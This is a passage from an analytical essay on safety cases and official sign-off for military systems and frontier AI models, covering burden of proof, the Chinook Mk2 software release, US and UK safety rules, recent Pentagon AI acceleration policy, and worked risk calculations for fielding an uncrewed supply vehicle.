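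Growing capability weakens the inability argument but appears to strengthen the argument from capability. If a new version of the model breaks into the practice network on three attempts out of 20, the inability argument has clearly failed, yet somebody who argued that the model was too capable to fail would count the same result as support. A developer who keeps testing can therefore find out when the inability argument stops working, whereas no test result would count against the argument from capability.

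An inability argument can also stop being valid without a new version of the model. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can change markedly with prompting or with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A model that fails with a plain text box may succeed once somebody gives it better tools. The claim therefore has to specify the tools and access that users will have, and somebody has to repeat the tests when these change.

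Once a developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, the developer has to show that something stops the model from using that ability, such as refusals, filters or limits on who may use the model. These safeguards, like the ones OpenAI added for GPT-6 Astra, need their own evidence. Testing them is harder than testing for inability because an attacker can study a filter and look for a way around it. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, somebody who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

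A safety case for continuing to train a model is harder still, because it has to cover abilities the model does not have yet. A developer could pause at intervals, test the model and argue that it will not acquire a dangerous ability before the next pause. This is an inability argument combined with a forecast. The developer relies less on the forecast when the intervals are shorter and the model still fails at easier tasks. Once the model begins to succeed on tasks only slightly easier than the dangerous one, the developer no longer has enough margin to justify training until the next pause without further safeguards.

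## What officials should require before sign-off

Officials have to be persuaded before a developer may continue training a frontier model or soldiers may ride in a new armoured vehicle. They almost never have complete evidence. How they treat the gaps depends on the *burden of proof*, which determines who has to show that the system is safe and who wins if neither side presents evidence.

### Who has to prove it

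A strict rule bars soldiers from using a system until somebody has shown that it is safe, while a lenient rule lets them use it until somebody has shown that it is unsafe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, so the choice between them matters only when the evidence is thin.

Suppose an army considers 100 new systems, 20 of them dangerous. Testing shows whether each of 60 systems is safe but leaves 40 in doubt, including 8 dangerous ones. A strict rule that rejects systems in doubt would keep 32 safe ones from soldiers, while a lenient rule that releases them would give soldiers 8 dangerous ones. On these invented figures, a reasonable person could defend either rule. But the rule also affects how much testing developers do. Under the lenient rule, a developer can sell a system without testing it, and every test risks losing the sale. Under the strict rule, the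 developer loses the sale if the system's safety remains in doubt. Developers might then leave 70 systems in doubt under the lenient rule and only 15 under the strict one. If one in five of those systems is dangerous, the lenient rule would release 14 dangerous systems and the strict rule would hold back 12 safe ones.

The developer should carry the burden of proof because it holds most of the information. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing in 2001 for special operations. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the ministry did not secure access to the software source code, so it could not show that the modified cockpit electronics met British airworthiness standards. Under a lenient rule that allowed flight unless someone showed the helicopters were unsafe, the RAF could have flown them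 because nobody could examine their software.

The people who bear the harm also have the least say. Soldiers do not negotiate the contract, and they board the helicopter under orders. Mark Stephens, a solicitor for families bereaved by the 1994 Chinook crash, said "the state holds the records, the families live with the consequences" (Sky News' *Legal challenge over fatal 1994 RAF Chinook crash thrown out* (2026)).

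Wrongly refusing a system is also easier to undo than wrongly approving one, because a developer can return next month with better evidence, while deaths are permanent. This argument is strong in peacetime but weaker in war, when refusing a safe system can kill people too. The Mk3s were still in their hangars almost seven years after delivery, and the cost of the programme was on course to exceed £422 million (Public Finance's *Chinook procurement slammed* (2008)). Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said the resulting shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan had put British troops at greater risk.

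The Mk3 is the strongest example against the strict rule, but Leigh blamed the decision to buy the aircraft without the code. A buyer that expects to demand evidence can write access to it into the contract while the supplier still wants the order. Requiring proof does much less damage if everyone knows about the requirement before the purchase.

### How strong the proof must be

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before an official accepts a claim. It should depend on what a mistake would cost. Call the harm from releasing an unsafe system H, and the harm from refusing a safe one D. If the official thinks the system is safe with probability p, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and refusing it has an expected cost of p × D. Releasing it is the better choice when:

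> (1 − p) × H < p × D, which means p > H / (H + D)

The more harm an unsafe system would do compared with the harm of refusing a safe one, the surer an official should be before signing. If releasing an unsafe system would do nine times as much harm, the official should be more than 90% sure that the system is safe, and if it would do 99 times as much, more than 99% sure. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a flawed helicopter that is the only alternative to a mined road, anything above 50% is enough.

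The formula shows which way to lean, but it can't establish whether an official is really 99% sure, and people are poor at judging such numbers. He also needs to define "safe", because the severity of a failure affects both how often the claim can allow it and how confident he should be in the claim. The National Research Council committee gives the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" only causes delay, so one in 10,000 hours may be tolerable, while a wrong "go" might kill people and should happen at most once in 100 million hours.

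Testers could support the first figure with hours of failure-free operation, but nobody could run a signal long enough to support the second. A more severe hazard therefore usually needs more testing and also a different kind of evidence, such as a proof or a simple independent safeguard.

### Claims, evidence and expertise

The National Research Council committee's 2007 report proposed a test for software that people depend on. The test requires explicit claims, evidence that supports them, and expert developers.

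An explicit claim should describe what happens in the world, which may differ from what the software does at its inputs and outputs. The committee cites an Airbus A320 that landed in heavy winds at Warsaw in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, but the landing disproved the claim that mattered, which was that reverse thrust would be blocked only in the air.

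The committee places the burden of proof where the strict rule does, holding that a system "whose dependability is unknown cannot be regarded as dependable". It adds that developers generally cannot produce strong evidence once they have finished building, so an official who first asks for it a month before release is probably too late.

Developers often offer the quality of their process in place of evidence about the product. This works in a factory, where a company that makes a million identical bolts can test 500 of them, learn how good its process is and infer the quality of the rest. A software company makes a different program each time, so it has no such sample. The committee accepts that better processes can lead to better software, but finds the link too weak to serve as evidence that a particular program is dependable.

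The committee also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a case should take at most a tenth of the effort of making it. If engineers spent twenty working years on a case, an independent assessor should be able to check it in two or less. If it would take ten, the argument is probably so tangled that the assessor would have to redo the work, and the official would in effect be relying on the developer's word. The rule limits how much review a good case should need, but it isn't a reason to stop a review early, as happened when a firm signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports.

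The committee lets developers choose their own methods, so their expertise matters more. It also concedes that meeting the standard may be too expensive for some systems. The buyer can then accept less dependability and ask for fewer functions, or the system may be impossible to build with today's technology. If a company says its product is too complex to assess, the official has a reason to ask for a simpler one.

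### The Chinook Mk 2

In the early 1990s the Ministry of Defence sent its Chinooks back to Boeing to be upgraded to the Mk 2 standard, which the RAF calls the HC-2. The upgraded engines had Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC), software that regulates the flow of fuel. A fault in this software can starve an engine of fuel or make it run too fast.

Before squadrons could fly the Chinook Mk 2, the Ministry's own test establishment at Boscombe Down had to advise on it. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the establishment could not support the release in 1993. It could not verify the FADEC software or adequately quantify its unpredictable performance, and it called the risk "unquantifiable". According to Computer Weekly's *Defence minister misleads Commons over Chinook*, Boscombe Down's assessors said it was "essential" to rewrite the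 software before the aircraft entered service.

EDS-Scicon, an independent contractor, also examined the code but read less than 20% of it. It found 485 anomalies and abandoned the assessment because there were so many (Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*). An anomaly is not necessarily a dangerous fault. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* puts about 150 of them in the documentation, about 240 in the software's primary lane and about 80 in its backup lane. If the unread code had anomalies at the same rate, it held nearly 2,000 more. Nobody could tell the official how many of those would matter in flight.

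Computer Weekly reports that the Ministry argued for going ahead because the FADEC had never caused an accident and was not critical to safety. Neither argument was strong. In 1989 an engine ran too fast during a ground test of a pre-production FADEC at a Boeing site in Delaware, damaging the helicopter. The Ministry sued the companies responsible. A defence minister later told Parliament that the manufacturers had then redesigned the software, so the version on the Mk 2 was "of a very different standard" (Hansard (1999)). The redesign is a fair reason not to hold the 1989 failure against the new version, but it also means that the old version's successful hours could not count as evidence for the new one, which in 1993 had not yet entered RAF service.

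The second argument, that the software could not endanger the aircraft, is hard to reconcile with the precautions that Boscombe Down recommended and the Ministry adopted. The crew had to land as soon as possible if an engine switched by itself to its backup mode or behaved in an unexplained way. They also had to test the engine overspeed protection before flight.

On 9 November 1993, Sir Donald Spiers, the Ministry's Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release that included these precautions and limited the helicopter's weight to 18 tonnes so that it could still land acceptably on one engine. The Assistant Chief of the Air Staff then issued the RAF's own release, which was essentially identical. A second signature protects people only if the second official re-examines the evidence.

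The interim release was a compromise between barring the Mk 2 and clearing it fully, and some of its limits were sensible. The weight limit reduced the consequences of losing one engine, whatever the reason. It gave much less protection against a fault that affected both engines at once, and both engines had controllers of the same design. A restriction on use can make up for missing evidence only if it works whatever the unknown fault is.

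The Ministry also had a reason to hurry. Commanders in Northern Ireland had moved most troop transport to helicopters from 1988, after terrorists attacked an Army bus, and the upgrade was taking Chinooks out of service faster than Boeing returned them. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents bereaved families, quotes a passage in which Philip's panel accepted that commanders had to take account of the danger of moving troops by road. That danger might have justified releasing the Mk 2 for those journeys. But an official cannot weigh the risk of an ambush against a risk that his own experts call unquantifiable. He would have needed at least a rough upper limit on the FADEC's failure rate, or a rule that reserved the aircraft for journeys where going by road was clearly more dangerous.

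#### The loss of ZD576

On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2, ZD576, left RAF Aldergrove in Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness. It carried four crew and 25 passengers, nearly all senior members of the security and intelligence services in the province. The aircraft had reached the detachment two days earlier and had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade. At 17:59 it hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in low cloud, killing everyone on board.

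Nobody has established that the FADEC had anything to do with the crash, so the crash does not prove that the release was wrong. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The engineering investigator found signs that both engines were working normally, and no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the accident, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. He also said he could not positively verify that the aircraft had been serviceable. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the most probable cause was that the crew chose too slow a rate of climb to clear the high ground, but could not determine a definite cause.

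Two senior officers who reviewed the Board's report nevertheless found both pilots grossly negligent. RAF regulations allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip and colleagues concluded that the officers had presumed negligence because the pilots were responsible for the aircraft, a presumption the regulations did not allow. They recommended setting the finding aside, and the government did so in 2011.

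Anyone who wants to release a helicopter has to show that it is safe, so gaps in the evidence count against release. Gaps count in the pilots' favour when someone blames them for a crash, because the accuser has to prove it. A person can therefore believe that the pilots of ZD576 probably made a mistake and also that the Ministry should not have released the aircraft. The release should be judged on what officials knew in November 1993, and it would have been just as poorly supported if ZD576 had arrived safely.

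Parliament's Public Accounts Committee judged in 2000 that both the Chinook's acceptance process and its outcome were flawed. It did not believe there had been "sufficient independent assurance" of the software in 1994 or since (Computer Weekly's *Chinook*). The Ministry had told the committee that its experts at Boscombe Down were there only to give advice. Experts should only advise, because someone has to hold the authority to sign, but a signatory who rejects their advice should have to answer it point by point in writing. The Chinook's later safety record cannot show whether the software was safe in 1994, because the manufacturer updated it after the crash and the helicopter got its full release only in September 1998.

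The events of the day of the crash have become more disputed. Boscombe Down had suspended its test flights that June, while squadrons kept flying. Philip and colleagues thought such suspensions were not unusual and did not invalidate existing clearances. But West Coast Today's *Meet us and listen* (2026) reports that a recent High Court judgment records a Boscombe Down message, sent on the day of the crash, saying "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown". Such a message raises the question of whether anybody had a duty to reopen the 1993 decision when the experts' advice got worse, though it cannot show that the decision was wrong. A senior RAF officer seems to have seen the warnings as a problem of morale. In a draft memo days after the crash, he complained that Boscombe Down's stance did "nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft" (quoted by the blog Campaign4Change).

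The families are still asking for an independent inquiry into the aircraft's airworthiness. In June 2026 Sir Liam Fox, who had commissioned Philip's review as defence secretary, wrote to the prime minister that what the Ministry told the review about airworthiness "was not correct" (West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* (2026)). On 14 July (the date set in the High Court's *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence* (2026)), a judge refused the families a judicial review because they had applied too late. He did not rule on their evidence, and they plan to go to the European Court of Human Rights (West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*). By 10 July the Ministry had recalled around 280 files from its archive and examined about 220 of them. Officials searching an archive 32 years after a release are unlikely to find all the reasons for it, so the signatory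 should write them down on the day.

#### Pressure to accept

The officials who signed off the Chinook faced ordinary pressure. The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) surveyed major equipment the Ministry had accepted over five years and found that only 40% fully met the operational requirement on acceptance from the contractor. In half of the other cases, officials released the contractor from its duty to fix the shortfall, because they thought it did not matter or because users wanted the equipment. The Ministry ran further trials after acceptance on 90% of projects, and 40% of those trials revealed new problems. The decisions were largely qualitative, and the auditors recommended making them more quantitative.

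These figures are 25 years old and concern performance as well as safety. They still suggest that officials should expect the future users, who will bear the harm, to be among those asking for sign-off. The users' wish for the equipment is good evidence that they need it, but it is weak evidence about hazards that nobody has described to them.

### What British rules ask of the signatory

The Ministry of Defence guidance on applying Defence Standard 00-56 lists the minimum evidence that a safety case needs. Among other things, the case must show that:

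- the safety requirements are valid and match the system as the developer actually built it;
- the system meets them, or that something adequately makes up for each failure to do so;
- the people in key safety roles were competent;
- the system complies with the law and the contract.

The guidance also calls for a new safety case report before user trials, before production and before the system enters service. When a project goes ahead with gaps and restrictions, the team should plan how to remove them, and should not rush the decision to go ahead because a milestone is near.

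The duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from health and safety law and is stricter than it sounds. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English judges have held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a software rewrite for a helicopter fleet costs £4 million and cuts the chance of losing an aircraft with 30 people on board from 5% to 0.5% over the fleet's remaining life. On average it would save 1.35 lives. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit about £2.7 million. The cost is about one and a half times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the Ministry should pay for the rewrite. If it cost £40 million, the Ministry could probably refuse.

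Nobody can do this calculation for a risk that cannot be quantified. The Health and Safety at Work Act addresses this by reversing the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial, so an accused employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Crown is immune from prosecution under the Act, but individual Crown servants can be prosecuted, so an official who signs has a personal reason to want the calculation on file.

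After the Nimrod Review, the Ministry also changed who signs. Military flying now has named *duty holders* at three levels, usually the head of the service, a senior commander and the station commander. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life in the flying he controls. A duty holder who cannot make that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must pass it up a level or stop the flying. This addresses one weakness of the Chinook release, which no commander in daily contact with the crews had to sign. It doesn't help much if the duty holder's information comes entirely from the project team, as the assurances about Ajax did. AI projects have a further layer of approval under JSP 936.

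### What American rules ask

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and had an amendment in 2023. Engineers rank each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two into a risk level, which determines who may accept the risk. For a hazard that could kill somebody, it works out like this:

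| Chance of the accident over one vehicle's life | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the users has to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. This gives the people who would be harmed a say, although the British auditors found that users may also press for release.

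The probability bands are wide. In a fleet of 589 vehicles, the size of the Ajax order, if each vehicle has just under a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, the chance of at least one in the fleet is 45%. If each vehicle's chance is one in a million, the fleet's is about 0.06%. Both hazards are rated "serious" and go to the same official, so he should ask for the probability as well as the rating.

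The standard treats software differently, because its authors accept that nobody can reliably estimate how often a software function will fail. Engineers classify the software by how much control it has, and the classification decides how closely they must examine it. For software that could contribute to a death:

| Control category | What the software does | What the developer must analyse |
|---|---|---|
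| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anything else to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent safeguard has time to act | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
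| Influential | Gives the operator information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on acting on it | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and gives no safety information | Nothing specific to safety |

In the first four categories the developer must also run tests aimed specifically at safety. The most useful rule covers work the developer leaves out. If the developer does not finish the analysis for the most critical software, the programme must record a high risk, and the manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the top acquisition official to accept that risk. The programme therefore cannot make up for missing evidence by guessing a low probability.

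The standard did not apply to the British Chinook. If it had, the helicopter's full-authority engine controller (FADEC) would probably have counted as autonomous or semi-autonomous, so engineers would have had to analyse all of its code. EDS-Scicon had read less than a fifth. The risk would have been rated high, and the argument that the FADEC had never caused an accident would not have lowered it.

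Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires an additional review by three senior officials for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. By the second review, testing has to show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and that it minimizes failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Commanders and operators also have to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

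Reviewing early helps because officials can still change the design or the contract, which nobody could do with the Chinook Mk3. But the directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected. So an AI system that recommends targets to an officer, who must approve each one, may never reach the senior review, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

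### Ten questions before signing

Officials rarely have time to read a whole safety case, but they can question the people who present it. Each question below comes with an answer that should prevent sign-off, at least until someone gives a better one.

1. What exactly am I permitting, with which software version, where and until when? *"It's safe to operate."* Ministers got this answer about Ajax.

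2. What would have to happen in the first year for you to admit that the claim was wrong? *"Nothing, if crews follow the procedures."* This blames the crew for every accident before it has happened.

3. What rate of serious harm have you ruled out, with what confidence, and how many of the hours came after the last change? *"It has never failed."* An official can work out the bound if somebody gives him the hours, so a refusal to give them is informative too.

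4. Can our own engineers read the code, the test logs and the fault reports? *"The contract doesn't allow it."* The Ministry spent years and hundreds of millions of pounds on this answer with the Chinook Mk3.

5. Which parts has nobody examined, and why? *"The reviewers stopped because they were finding too many problems."* If a review ends early for this reason, the unread part is more worrying than the part they read.

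6. Who has tried to prove the case wrong, and may I speak to them without you in the room? *"Our assessor was content with the paperwork."* The official should hear from an assessor who has seen the machine, and from any specialist who advised against release.

7. Who will keep to each restriction in the conditions of the first deployment, and how do you know? *"It's in the manual."* Ajax crews had instructions too, for checks that they might have been unable to do in combat.

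8. What was the risk rating before you counted the safeguards, and am I senior enough to accept it? *"It was high, but the new monitor brings it down to medium."* If nobody has tested the monitor, the high rating still applies and the decision belongs to somebody more senior.

9. Who will come to harm if I refuse, and how long would the missing evidence take? *"We would miss the in-service date."* A missed date is a cost to the programme, and it does not justify a risk to life. If the answer is that soldiers will drive down a mined road for six months, the official has a real comparison to make, and should ask for the numbers on both sides.

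10. What will cancel this approval? *"We'll review it if there's an accident."* The National Research Council committee describes a protection system whose designers assume that it will have to act no more than ten times a year. If it turns out to act far more often, they should take it out of service or protect it in some other way until somebody has re-examined the case. The official should write such triggers into the approval, and name the person who has to watch for them.

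## Fielding a system before the evidence is complete

When a new system would replace a dangerous one, every extra month of testing keeps soldiers exposed to the old system's dangers. An official who refuses to approve the new system for lack of evidence is choosing to prolong that exposure. The refusal may still be right, but the official should know roughly how much harm the delay could cause.

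### The case for speed

To be worth fielding, an imperfect system only has to be better than what soldiers use now. Suppose crews on a mined road suffer ten casualties a year, and a new vehicle would cut that to four. If the army waits two years for a better vehicle that would cut it to one, the delay causes twelve extra casualties, and the better vehicle needs four years in service to make up for them. Delay did this kind of harm when the RAF's Chinook Mk3s stood in hangars while troops in Afghanistan went short of helicopters.

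Opponents also adapt while testers work. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that Ukraine has changed its drones, software and tactics within days. AI models benefit from retraining on recent data from the front, but testing one version for review can take longer than building the next. If an enemy changes its jamming every six weeks and a full test of an updated drone takes eight, each update reaches the front two weeks after the jamming it resists has disappeared.

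Some evidence comes only from use, because test ranges have no real enemy and no crews who have been tired for months. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), an analysis from an American think tank, describes a plausible way for the United States to get ahead of China by learning faster and being quicker to replace what does not work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace of acquisitions" among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 exposed.

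These are good arguments, but each depends on a condition. Delay leads to more deaths only if the new system would replace something worse. Frequent updates help only if the new version really is better, and somebody has to check that. Use produces evidence only if people record what happens and act on it in time. For example, the Israeli recordings of the Patriot's clock error did not lead to a clear warning before the attack on Dhahran.

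### What the Pentagon changed in 2025 and 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, argues for moving quickly in an AI strategy that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. His reasons are that AI will redefine warfare over the next decade, that the United States must build on its lead, and that commercial models now improve too quickly for the department to rely on old ones. He does not estimate either risk.

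Hegseth orders officials to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the Pentagon's safety process is its own policy, including the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Hegseth does not mention that directive, so it is unclear whether he meant the board to be able to waive the review.

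The strategy also requires officials to track how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The last two measures will largely determine which systems get more money. The public text includes no requirement to count failures or injuries. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that barriers in areas such as testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Slow testing can be an operational risk, but so can a fault that testing would have found.

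How much testing can show in 30 days depends on how many copies of the model run at once. One copy running continuously accumulates 720 hours, and if none of them contains a failure, the 3/n rule supports a claim of less than one failure in 240 hours. A hundred copies running in realistic simulations would support a claim of less than one in 24,000 hours. Testing can therefore produce useful evidence by a short deadline if the department pays for a lot of parallel testing and the simulations resemble conditions in service.

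The department had cut its independent testing staff the year before. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Before the cuts, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

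GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining officers told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The officers described a risk and did not identify a weapon that had already hurt someone. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

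In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth in which Democratic members of Congress cited further figures from the audit. According to the letter, the test office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense reports from the same audit that the list held 173 programmes before the test office removed 90. It adds that some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged, so the shorter list exaggerates the loss of oversight. More worryingly, the letter reports that the test office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, a route for fielding systems quickly. Some officers suspected that the services might use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

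The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a military access card, and an official justified the change by saying adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is real, but the reports were unclassified, and outsiders used them to check the department's claims about its weapons.

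Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticise the strategy without defending the old rules. They call the removal of barriers "necessary, but insufficient", because the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now lets in. In May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Their best point is that skipping the evaluation may slow adoption, because soldiers learn to distrust a model if nobody has studied how it fails, and they will work around a system they distrust.

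Some evidence suggests that speed and testing can go together. GAO found in December 2025 that leading companies involve testers early and test repeatedly as a product develops, and that Pentagon policy for its main purchasing routes largely failed to reflect this. According to the letter from Warren and her colleagues, the department had not acted on any of the audit's 13 recommendations by August. Wood and Hamilton also want review to run alongside development, so that engineers do not have to redo every version built on a defect. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could take or ignore the advice. This would probably produce better evidence, but a firm's own adviser should not replace the independent assessor.

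The department has kept to this course since. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and made assurance one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it assigned no office and no money to the work. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy for warships and Marine units that makes the same trade-off and sets up a council to approve in advance wartime changes to deployment rules. In October Hegseth told officials to identify rules that slow adoption and that the department could change without Congress (ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*). On 27 October his under secretary for research ordered a study of how commercial AI gets approval for classified networks, including whether one approval could serve several parts of the department (MeriTalk's *Pentagon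 Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*).

Congress may push the other way. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the department to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties. GAO has also suggested that legislators consider explicitly requiring oversight of the rapid projects. At the end of November 2026 negotiators were working on the next defence act (Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over the committees in January. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate's armed services committee and Adam Smith the House's (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)).

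### A decision about the supply vehicle

Suppose an army at war supplies an outpost by crewed convoy, and mines and drones on the road cause two casualties a month. The uncrewed supply vehicle described earlier could do the job in 500 hours a month. It has driven 1,000 hours on a road that the army accepts as similar, without hitting anybody. All the figures are invented, and for simplicity each failure of the vehicle injures one person. The calculation ignores any protection from the speed limiter and the stop system, because the evidence for them still has gaps.

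After 1,000 test hours without a failure, the worst rate the tests have not ruled out is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Even at that rate, using the vehicle 500 hours a month might cause 1.5 casualties a month, slightly fewer than the 2 it would prevent, so fielding it looks like the better choice.

The bound is still thirty times the developer's claimed rate of one strike in 10,000 hours. An observer who started out treating every failure rate as equally plausible would now be about 98% sure that the vehicle injures fewer people than the convoys do, but would give it less than a 10% chance of meeting the developer's claim. An official could reasonably field the vehicle because of the 98% figure, but would be wrong to tell soldiers that it had been shown to meet the claim.

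The convoys would keep suffering casualties while the missing evidence was collected. One vehicle would need another 58 months to complete 30,000 hours, and the convoys would suffer about 116 casualties in that time. Ten vehicles could finish in under six months, with about 12 casualties.

The decision is sensitive to how and where the army uses the vehicle, though:

| Monthly situation | Casualties prevented | Casualties the vehicle might cause |
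|---|---|---|
| 500 hours, replacing every convoy | 2 | up to 1.5 |
| 1,000 hours, because commanders add deliveries that no convoy used to make | 2 | up to 3 |
| 1,000 hours, replacing convoys on a second, equally dangerous road as well | 4 | up to 3 |
| 500 hours on a road with three times as many people on foot | 2 | up to 4.5 |
| 500 hours, after a ceasefire cuts convoy casualties to one every two months | 0.5 | up to 1.5 |
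| 500 hours in snow, which the tests never included | 2 | unknown |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. Uncrewed deliveries put no drivers in danger, so commanders will be tempted to order more of them. The extra trips save no convoy crews, and each one increases the danger to people on the road. The break-even point is about 667 hours a month.

The two casualties a month are also an estimate. If they come from twelve casualties in six months, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 3.5 a month, and at the low end the comparison favors the convoys. The convoy casualties are also soldiers, whereas the vehicle might hit villagers who gain nothing from the deliveries. Comparing the totals treats an injured villager and an injured driver as equal. The army might decide that they are, but it should make that decision openly.

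### What to do with partial evidence

An official who decides to field the vehicle can still reduce the harm it does if the optimistic view is wrong. The tools for reducing that harm work and fail in different ways.

Narrower use removes the situations for which the evidence is weakest. Suppose 80% of the people on foot are in one village. If a driver takes over there, and the danger is proportional to the number of people, the bound falls from 1.5 casualties a month to 0.3. However, this puts some drivers back in danger. Such restrictions also tend to be followed less strictly over time, since a tired squad with no driver available will be tempted to let the vehicle drive itself through the village. A map lock that stops the vehicle at the first house is more reliable than an order to use a driver.

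**Independent limits on behaviour**, such as the speed limiter, protect people without relying on the driving software, but the enemy can exploit them. If the vehicle stops for anything the size of a crouching person, an enemy can halt it with a dummy and attack the soldiers who come to recover it. Requiring a human to approve each action is also a limit, but a weak one when the machine is fast. Kane and Chaudhry report that an AI-supported system helped American forces generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, so ten officers dividing the targets and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

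With a **staged release**, the army sends one vehicle for a month and adds more only if the first does well. This limits the harm while the army knows least about the vehicle. If the first month passes without a failure, the total rises to 1,500 hours and the bound drops to 2 failures per 1,000 hours. But the first unit often has the most motivated crews and the developer's engineers on hand, so its results make the vehicle look better than it is. Programme managers may also move to the next stage because the scheduled date has arrived, whatever the results.

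**Monitoring in service** finds problems sooner if people record near misses as well as injuries. Suppose the vehicle's true rate is one strike per 1,000 hours, with ten near misses for every strike. In a month of 500 hours, there is a 39% chance of a strike but a 99% chance of at least one near miss. Monitoring fails when nobody has time to read the data. The Pentagon's test office lost access to its data at a time when it also had fewer people to use it.

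An **expiry date** ends the permission unless somebody renews it, so the burden of proof returns to whoever wants to continue. Adding a limit on operating hours, for example six months or 3,000 hours, whichever comes first, covers the case where commanders double the number of trips. The expiry date won't work if the army has sent its truck drivers elsewhere, because letting the permission lapse would then cut off the outpost, and the official will renew it whatever the evidence shows.

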